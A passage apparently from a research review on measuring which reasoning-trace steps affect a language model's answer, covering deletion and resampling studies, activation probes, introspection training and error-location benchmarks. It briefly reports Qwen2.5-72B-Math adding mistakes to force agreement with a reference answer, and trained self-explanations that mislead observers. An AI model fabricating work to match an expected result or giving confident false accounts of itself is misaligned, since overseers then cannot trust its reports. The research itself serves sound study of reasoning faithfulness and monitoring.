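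attainability = 1 − (perplexity of the shortened text − perplexity of the full trace) / (perplexity of the bare answer − perplexity of the full trace)

If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer has 12 and the shortened text has 4, the shortened text's attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, which just passes. A bare answer scores 0.

Nikankin and colleagues also drop every step that states the answer or is enough to produce it by itself. They leave out problems the model can solve without reasoning, and ignore everything after the trace first becomes sufficient to produce the answer. Across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of math problems, the remaining steps made up on average 18% to 31% of the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

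Most steps can be deleted, but it is less clear which ones. The researchers got those figures by deleting steps starting with those that seemed to influence later steps least. Deleting in random order left 22% to 33% of the steps, almost as few, and in one of the ten comparisons it left fewer. Several different small sets of steps may therefore be enough. Whether a step counts as important can depend on which one the researchers delete first, as with the two payments sources in the outage explanation.

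Five tries are also very few. A set of steps whose true success rate is 60% will pass the sufficiency test about a third of the time, and the procedure can retry a failed deletion after another one succeeds. The true minimum may therefore be somewhat larger than the reported one. Because the method uses only traces that ended correctly, it can't show which step led a model to a wrong answer.

### Steps with no measurable effect

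Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to count "decorative" steps, which look like reasoning but have almost no effect on the answer. They slightly change the numbers in a step, force the model to answer, and record how much its confidence in its original answer shifts. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to test whether the step can produce the answer without them. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two shifts.

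Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 10% when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.26. The model could use the step but didn't need it when the earlier steps were intact, as with a check that repeats an earlier calculation.

A later version of the paper covers models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, its accuracy stayed largely the same, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

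These shares probably overestimate how many steps have no effect. The method forces an answer right after the step, so a plan that shapes the next fifty steps can score close to zero. An early calculation can too, if the model is still far from any answer, which would fit the finding that later steps tend to score higher. The altered numbers are also text that the model didn't write, and Macar and colleagues found that a model may ignore such text. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a newer measure that changes the model's parameters instead of its text and records how its confidence in the answer shifts.

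The steps that don't affect the answer may come mostly at the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and called the sentence that raised the model's confidence most the commitment boundary. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The ratio matters because every trace has a largest rise, even if no sentence stands out. After the boundary, confidence stayed high to the end.

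They tested three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Gemma 4 typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, the models often favored one answer confidently and later dropped it. Afterward, they often kept rechecking an answer that no longer changed.

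To test the boundary, the researchers altered a share of the numbers on one side of it in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems. This is how often the model kept its answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the later numbers, they left the earlier text intact, and that text was already enough to produce the answer. When they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the errors. The bottom right figure shows that the later text can affect the answer. When half of its numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, even though the model could still read a sound solution above it. Scalena and colleagues caution that a forced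 answer shows only what the model would say if stopped, and that later steps may have other uses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the model's internal activations instead of forcing an answer. At each step they estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. They studied nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks in mathematics, logic, planning and general knowledge. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with a range from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task. A mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may reasonably show its work before it states an answer it already favors.

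In 58.0% of the mismatched steps, the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is the best evidence that they did nothing. Replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Li and colleagues also found that stopping at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than stopping at a random step, but this is weaker evidence because a random stop may come before the model has settled on an answer.

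The three studies use different definitions, so their percentages measure different quantities. All three found that a large part of many traces has little effect on the answer, at least for problems with short answers that a program can check. There is much less evidence about open-ended work, which may have no single answer.

### Why a step the argument needs can have no effect

Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression, such as "not (true and false)". The part in brackets is false, so the whole expression is true. The step that works out the brackets is load-bearing, because if the brackets came out true, the answer would be false. But a capable model will get the right answer 100% of the time whether it continues from before or after that step, so the step's advantage is zero.

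If someone deletes a necessary step, the model can work it out again, in writing or internally. Advantage measures whether a step changed the answer the model was likely to reach. As the formula above shows, it shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain to take the step, even if the step is necessary.

A model can need its trace as a whole even if no single step has any advantage. When Qwen3-1.7B switched to thinking mode, the share of responses whose chance of ending correctly was above 50% from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But they estimated those chances by letting the model reason to the end, so a high chance at the start may only mean that its reasoning reliably succeeds. The model might still fail if it had to answer immediately.

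A sentence can also affect the model's answer without being needed to justify it. Sentence 13 in the binary problem changed the course of the model's reasoning, but the argument for 19 doesn't need it. The first digit takes three binary digits and the other four take four each, so the total is 3 + 16 = 19, and no conversion to decimal is needed. Sentence 13 was a decision about what to try next, so it could not be true or false in the way a premise can.

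Sometimes no single step has much effect but many together do. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer parts of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Du and colleagues left the hint in place in a test on everyday moral judgments, and only 15% of responses with a hint contained a consequential step, compared with 58% of responses without a hint. The models and questions differed, but redundancy between the hint and the reasoning text could explain both results. If the hint alone is enough to produce the answer, the text has a measurable effect only when the hint is removed.

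Suppose the owner resamples the outage explanation 50 times from just before "nothing else changed" and 50 times from just after it, and the model names the update as the cause 49 times in each set. The sentence has no advantage, probably because the model's answer was already set before it, but the conclusion still depends on that sentence.

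## Can models and readers recognise the steps that mattered?

People and language models are both poor at identifying, from the text alone, the steps that affected a model's output. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations do better, so the activations contain information that readers don't get from the text. Training can teach a model to report whether a hint changed its answer, but there appears to be no published test of whether a model can name the decisive steps in its own reasoning.

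It is hard to tell which steps mattered by reading a trace, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and the text doesn't contain that. The same sentence might matter in a weak model's trace but make no difference in a strong model's.

### Models as judges

Du and colleagues compared judges' ratings with strict labels they made by resampling. Of 17,310 lasting shifts in the chance of the final answer, only 7,563 were both large enough to count as consequential and traceable to a single step. When they labeled steps using half of the continuations, the other half confirmed 97% to 99% of the labels.

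The labels are reliable but incomplete. In simulated traces, the labeling method found about three-quarters of the steps that changed the chance by 0.20, but only about half of those that changed it by 0.15. It also tended to attribute a gradual shift over five steps to just one of them.

Only about 2% of steps are consequential (0.5% in thinking mode), so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right at least 98% of the time without finding any consequential steps. Du and colleagues therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The area is the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about 0.02 on this data.

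Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels made from the other half.

The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step from it, then rated from −1 to 1 how much that step had changed the chance of the response reaching its final answer. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On problems from a competition outside the main set, it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling for those problems.

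The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had also written the responses, and it scored 0.021, no better than chance. This is the study's closest test of whether a model can recognize its own decisive steps, but it is weak evidence about larger models, and the prompt didn't tell the judge that the reasoning was its own. The researchers also tried asking judges to estimate the probability of the final answer at each point, then subtracting neighboring estimates. With this method, all four judges scored at about chance.

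### What training adds

Du and colleagues also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using steps whose effects they had already measured. The critics did much better than the untrained judges, but mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Final answer | Critics' precision-recall area | Noise ceiling | Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 0.55–0.60 | about 0.6 |
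| Right | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |

If a critic flags only one step in 200, more than half of its flags are correct when the response went wrong, compared with at most about one in six when the response went right. Precision also falls quickly as the critic flags more steps. In wrong responses, it drops to about half the ceiling once the critic flags 2% of steps.

Du and colleagues warn that critics may do well on wrong responses because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can find without following the reasoning. They also suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the insights that lead to a right answer.

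Another result supports the explanation that the critics relied on an easy cue, a step that announces a wrong answer. When the researchers measured each step's effect on the chance of the *correct* answer, the critics no longer did better on wrong responses, relative to chance. A step that announces a wrong answer has little effect on this measure if the model was already unlikely to answer correctly. Overall scores were also lower, at 0.028 to 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60.

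Larger critics did no better than small ones on the original measure. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. That may be too pessimistic, because larger critics were better at predicting effects on the correct answer. The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the work on responses by Qwen3-8B.

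### People reading a trace

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 English speakers with university degrees on reasoning traces for 15 school arithmetic problems. The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each of the 50 questions highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four, if removed, would change the target.

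To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most probable continuation, so only the deletion could change what it wrote. Participants also saw what the model wrote instead of the target, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the earlier sentence that matters to it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model writes about what to find first. A sensible reader would pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 meters, but removing it makes no difference, presumably because the question also gives the distance.

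Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. Accuracy was 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3-32B's, but there were so few questions per model that a handful of unusual ones could explain much of the difference.

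The test is harsher than it looks. It measures what changes the next sentence, whereas Du and colleagues measured what changes the final answer. Both models solved every problem, so many of the deletions probably had no effect on the answer. Easy problems also produce traces full of restatements and filler. People may do better on harder problems, where later steps use earlier results. Still, Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a sentence influenced a model just because it seems relevant.

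### Probes on the model's activations

Nobody reading the trace can see the activations behind it, the numbers a model computes as it processes each word. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these activations reveal which steps matter. They used their search for the smallest set of steps that still leads to the right answer, and labeled steps as follows:

1. They estimated how strongly each step influences each later step, by calculating how a small change in the earlier text's numerical representation would alter the probability of the later text.
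2. Starting from the last step, they worked backward and kept the most influential steps, adding more until the set passed their tests of sufficiency and attainability. They labeled the steps left out as removable.
3. They ran their deletion search on the steps that were left, and labeled those that survived as important.

The researchers did not label steps deleted in the third stage, because they considered them neither clearly important nor clearly removable. Leaving these steps out makes the classification easier than it would be on a full trace.

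The probes were small neural networks that took in the activations from all the model's layers, averaged over the words of a step. They reached 80% to 84% accuracy across five models and two sets of mathematics problems. Guessing would give 50%, because there were equal numbers of important and removable steps. A model's activations at a step depend only on the text up to that point, so the signal that a step is important is there before the model writes the later steps that use it. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when the probes were given activations from a step processed without the problem and the earlier reasoning.

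Some important steps can be hard for a reader to tell from removable ones. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, for example, "Let's analyze." was removable and "Let's compute vectors." was important. The probe classified both correctly. It also did much better than a combination of simple features, such as a step's length, position and stock phrases.

The labels relied partly on influence scores calculated from the same model whose activations the probe reads, so the probe might have learned to recover those scores instead of detecting whether the model needed the step. To check, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by deleting steps in random order, without influence scores. Probes trained on these labels still reached 75% to 83% accuracy. With labels assigned at random, accuracy fell to 50%, as expected.

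### Why the outside reader did worse

An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified at most 60% of steps correctly, even when given the whole trace. It also did badly when Nikankin and colleagues used it to choose which steps to delete. Its choices left 31% to 43% of the steps, and random deletion left fewer in all ten comparisons.

The comparison favors the probes in two ways. The probes learned from many labeled steps, while Gemini had no examples. The researchers also asked Gemini whether later sentences would lose their logical support, whereas the labels record whether the model still reached the right answer. Gemini may have judged the logic well but scored lower because the model could reach the right answer without a step that the argument needed. ModernBERT, a small text model that the researchers trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the probes.

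The gap between these probes and Du and colleagues' critics is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones, but only 20 steps in 1,000 are important. It will flag 16 important steps and 196 unimportant ones, so about 8% of its flags will be right. That is in the same range as the critics' scores on correct responses. The two studies define importance differently, so the comparison is rough, but 80% accuracy on a balanced test is not enough to find rare steps reliably.

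*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses probes to predict resampling importance itself. A probe needs only the activations from a single reading, so a good one could make it practical to monitor a model as it works. Resampling takes too much compute for that. The paper reports that the probes identify important sentences with "reliable accuracy". It also argues that importance scores probably reflect something real in the model's computation, since activations can predict them. That doesn't quite follow, because plans and doubts tend to score highly under resampling, and a probe could do fairly well just by recognizing them.

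### Information a model holds but doesn't report

The activations don't seem to contain private information that the text lacks. A model computes its activations from the text, and Nikankin and colleagues found that predicting which steps mattered to a model didn't require that model's own activations. They gave one model's traces to another model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. It predicted which steps mattered to the first model about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. A capable reader therefore seems to form some representation of which steps matter, but it is difficult to get that information out in words.

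But different models don't seem to represent it in the same way. When the researchers translated one model's activations into another's format and applied the second model's probe, accuracy fell to 50–70%. The translation may have lost some of the relevant information.

None of this shows that a model uses the information a probe finds, or that it could report it. Nikankin and colleagues did not ask the five models they probed to report it. Du and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison within one model. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.021 when they asked it to judge its own responses, and about 0.25 after they trained it as a critic and read a number directly from its final layer. But part of the improvement may be a new skill learned in training rather than access to something the model already represented.

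### Asking the model directly

If a model has the information but can't report it, training on accurate reports might help. The clearest test so far used hints in the question rather than steps in the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. They asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what, then removed the hint to check the prediction.

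The answer changed in roughly half of cases, but before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in fewer than 9%. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on examples of what really happened got the whole prediction exactly right 83% of the time, up from 9%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, got 58% right when trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. The researchers take the gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

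At least part of that lead has a simpler explanation. The trained copy has roughly the same knowledge as the original, so it can answer the question without the hint and predict that the original would give the same answer, while Llama has to predict Qwen's answer without sharing its knowledge. That shortcut would be much less useful for identifying a consequential step in a long trace, because the model would have to predict how its reasoning might have continued without that step. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict what happens when researchers replace some of Qwen's internal activations, which is harder to work out from general knowledge. Qwen still did better than Llama, but by a smaller margin, 64% to 54%.

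Training also improves reports about lasting preferences. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of decisions. It also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

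Guesswork can't explain this, because the weights were random and the original models' reports hardly correlated with them. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training may have given the models stored facts about their own preferences. A model could then report that it gives weight to price, for example, by recalling a stored fact, without observing how it made any particular decision. Naming a consequential step requires information about a particular trace, which a stored fact about the model can't supply.

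Larger models may learn to report some things about themselves without being trained to do so. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes to choose according to randomly generated preferences. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their descriptions of their preferences scored below zero for faithfulness. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to do both well, scoring 0.92 on the choices and 0.83 on faithfulness.

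The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the choices before it learned to describe them. When the researchers disabled parts of what training had added, one layer at a time, the effect appeared five or six layers earlier in the later, faithful version than in the unfaithful one. They suggest that the preferences had to move to the right place in the network before the model could report them. If the same is true of step importance, a probe could find the information in a model that cannot put it into words.

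Training can also make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of their unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Other models read a transcript, with or without the explanation, and predicted what the original model would do if the prompt were different. The untrained models' explanations didn't help these observers. After training, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behavior were often wrong. This held for models with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters.

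That is less encouraging than Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations generally help observers predict a model's choices. Unusual behavior may be harder to explain because a model can't rely on the reasons people usually give. Unusual behavior also matters more to anyone looking for the cause of a failure.

### Tests that nobody has run

A direct experiment would let a model finish a trace, ask it which step most changed its answer, and then resample around that step and several others. No one appears to have published this experiment for either small models or the strongest current ones. Nor does anyone seem to have trained a model to name its own consequential steps in words and checked its answers by resampling. Du and colleagues have released their continuations, so researchers already have suitable training data for small models. A good experiment would also train a second model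 on the same data, as Li and colleagues did, to see whether a model can explain itself better than another model can.

All the tests of step importance described here also use causal labels, so they don't measure whether a model can pick out the premise its conclusion logically depends on. A model that named "nothing else changed" as its most important step would score badly under resampling, even though it had told the shop's owner what to check.

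## Can models find the error in a line of reasoning, including their own?

The best models can find the first error in most solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. They are less reliable on olympiad proofs, where weaker models miss nearly every error. Many models correct a mistake less often in their own text than in the same text from a user, although this gap is small in most models trained to reason at length. Finding or correcting an error is not the same as finding the load-bearing step, which may contain no error.

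### Finding an error and fixing it

Early researchers were optimistic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques that would help people judge answers and help models improve their own. More capable models wrote better critiques, and in *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider this trend promising for supervising AI systems.

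A year later, Huang and colleagues found in *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often turned right answers into wrong ones and became less accurate overall. Some earlier methods had seemed to work because a program compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could revise only wrong answers.

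Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. The mistakes were plain enough that people with no special training almost always agreed on where the first one was. But GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of traces. PaLM 2 managed at most 25% on its own traces.

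GPT-4 scored 53% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn, 43% when it wrote out its reasoning about every step, and 40% when it read the whole trace and named a step. Across the models, more elaborate checking led to more false alarms on sound traces. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment gives the model another chance to object. If a checker wrongly rejects one sound step in 20, and its mistakes are independent, it will find fault with about 46% of sound 12-step traces.

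The researchers also tested whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake when they supplied its location. A program cut the model's trace just before the first mistake, had the model rewrite that step until it produced something different (up to eight tries), and let it continue to a new answer. For comparison, the program also did this at randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers put right: true location | Wrong answers put right: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
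|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Giving the model the true location of the mistake helped on every task, so Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the mistake. But their claim that models "can correct" mistakes is generous, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location. The procedure also helped the model by ruling out the original step, which by itself improves the odds of choosing a correct one when only a few alternatives are plausible.

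Repairs can also lower accuracy when most answers are already right. On the object puzzles, Tyen and colleagues calculate that these repairs would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The second figure is uncertain because it depends on just three of 45 correct answers becoming wrong. In a simulation where the error location was sometimes wrong, the gains outweighed the losses on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. No model in the study located errors that accurately across all five tasks.

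### Benchmarks for the first error

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions that open models wrote to mathematics problems, which ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. They stopped at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps should count as wrong. For example, a solution may wrongly get x = 2 and then use that value in valid algebra.

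A checker's score combines two success rates:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker correctly identifies the step with the error, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A checker that accepts everything scores zero, because a is zero.

In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9, so models have been able to find the first error in solutions of this kind for some time. However, the benchmark is easier than its sources suggest. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree on them, and those probably included many of the hardest cases.

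Scores fell sharply when the solutions came from stronger models and the problems required proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Annotators spent more than 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps and marked 42% wrong. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

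GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 models tested at naming the first error, with 69.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0. The weaker checkers failed by approving almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted that an equation held in general but showed this for only one value. The annotators rejected the step, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without comment.

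The strongest models scored higher when they judged every step and a program picked out the first one they had rejected than when they were asked for a single step. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that having to judge each step makes a capable model check more carefully. More reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120b's score at classifying steps from 61.5 to 74.6, whereas taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

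Pandit and colleagues also report that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But a checker can match the solver's score without finding any errors. If 60% of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves every step will also be right 60% of the time.

Newer models probably do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but there appear to be no published Hard2Verify scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have meanwhile moved to harder material and stricter marking. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 16 AI-written proofs of problems that mathematicians met in their own research. Referees found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. A checker must give both the location of an error and the right reason for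 it, because it can land on the right step by luck or object to it for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers undergraduate to doctoral mathematics, likewise scores a checker's verdict on the proof, the location it gives and its rationale.

### Checking with the right solution in hand

A checker might miss an error because it cannot solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this explanation by showing models a correct reference solution. Every solution to be checked was wrong, so the models only had to say where it first went wrong. These are the shares of first errors they located in solutions to competition-style problems, where random guessing would find about 10%:

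| Model | No reference | Reference solution | Reference adapted to the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 22% | 29% | 21% |

The reference solution helped less than one might expect, partly because a correct solution may take a different route. In one example, the flawed solution had six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference had three steps and no unknown, and none of its steps corresponded to the one that went wrong. For the last column of the table, each model first used the reference to rewrite the flawed solution, keeping the original approach and changing only what was necessary. Most models did this well in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, but the best model still located only about half of the errors.

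Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the first error in place when rewriting a solution, then made further mistakes so that the final answer would match the reference answer it had been given. In one such case, the model could do the crucial step correctly when it solved the problem from scratch.

Whether a model could solve a given problem was only weakly related to whether it located the error. Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, found that the models that were better at checking were roughly the ones that were better at mathematics. The two findings are compatible, because checking may require some mathematical skill even if solving a particular problem is a poor predictor of whether a model will follow someone else's solution to it.

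The paper's title is out of date for stronger models. None of the six models tested was a reasoning model. On ProcessBench, o1-mini, which is one, scored 88.9 on solutions to problems from the same competition collection without seeing a reference. The study still shows that locating an error takes more than knowing the right answer.

### A model's own mistakes

A model may miss an error in its own work because it can't recognize the error, or because it doesn't use an ability it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one example, a model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer began with that claim, it ended the answer without correcting it.

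Tsui measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers when the mistake is in the model's text ÷ share when it is in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means that the source of a mistake makes no difference to whether the model recovers from it, and 100% means that the model never recovers from mistakes in its own text. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%. The mistakes ranged from trivial slips to errors that other models had made in competition problems.

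Reasoning models mostly had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the mistake was in their own text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, reached the right answer on 91.6% of school problems when the mistake was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's, a blind spot of −0.03. But the 8-billion-parameter version had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

Tsui traces the gap to training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a change of mind. The typical reasoning trace contains 30 of them in one large collection and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the mistake shrank the average blind spot by 89%. However, every text in this test contained a mistake, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the problem Huang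 and colleagues had found.

The model's internal activations also differed depending on whether the mistake was in the user's message or the model's own text. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui calculated the average difference and shifted the activations toward those seen with a user's mistake. The models then corrected more of their own mistakes. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in a different way. Why a model should be worse at detecting an error in its own text is still an open question, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

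The models in the main test had not written the mistakes, so the 64.5% figure doesn't mean that models overlook two-thirds of their real errors because they wrote them. The two conditions also differ in more than the apparent author. A user's message invites a reply, while a model that has just finished an answer may stop. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's place in the conversation, not to authorship as such.

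Tsui also tried the experiment with mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same text came from the user, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes. So moving an explanation into a fresh conversation, as if someone else had written it, may expose a few errors that the model would otherwise miss. The models still missed most of the errors, which suggests that failing to recognize an error is usually the bigger problem.

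Comparisons between models lead to a similar conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 93% of the correct steps in its own olympiad solutions and 85% in GPT-5's, which looks like favoritism. But both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to spot. Both checkers found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models.

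A model's bias toward its own work is harder to rule out in tasks without a single right answer. If a model judges work by the same standards it used to produce it, it will tend to approve of the result even when the author's identity is hidden. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is good. Even the strongest models' work can fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

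### Why the first error may not be the load-bearing step

In a proof, the first error is often also the load-bearing step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how one false assertion can make a whole proof unsound even when every later step is valid in itself. If everything after that assertion depends on it, a checker that finds the error has also found the load-bearing step.

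In other explanations, the first error doesn't affect the answer. One of the PaLM 2 traces sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step puts three of them in order but omits "hypochlorite". The fifth step then lists all four in the correct order. A checker still gets full credit for identifying the fourth step as the error.

Right answers with mistakes in the reasoning are common. Of Tyen and colleagues' 300 logical deduction traces, 45 had right answers, and at least 39 of those 45 contained a mistake. In ProcessBench, the share of right answers with at least one wrong step in the reasoning rose from 3.5% on school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set.

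A right answer does not prove that the error was harmless to the argument, though. Two mistakes may have cancelled out, or the model may have guessed. To tell whether an error is load-bearing, a checker has to determine whether the conclusion would still follow without the faulty step, which first-error benchmarks don't test. Under Hard2Verify's strict marking, any faulty step makes the whole solution wrong. This suits a mathematics contest but doesn't distinguish a slip from a fatal gap.

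Sound explanations have load-bearing steps too. If everything in the outage explanation is true, the correct answer on a first-error benchmark is that there is no error. But the owner does not know this yet, and still needs to be told that "nothing else changed" is the claim to check first. A first-error score measures the outcome of checking, not the ability to choose where to start.

Unstated premises cause a different problem, because the answer on these benchmarks must be a step number and an unstated premise has no step of its own. Annotators can sometimes assign an omission to the step it makes wrong. In one olympiad proof, Claude Sonnet 4 missed a case when it divided the problem into cases, and the annotators marked that step wrong. This is much harder when no sentence mentions anything related to the missing premise, as with the assumption that the shop's two clocks agree.

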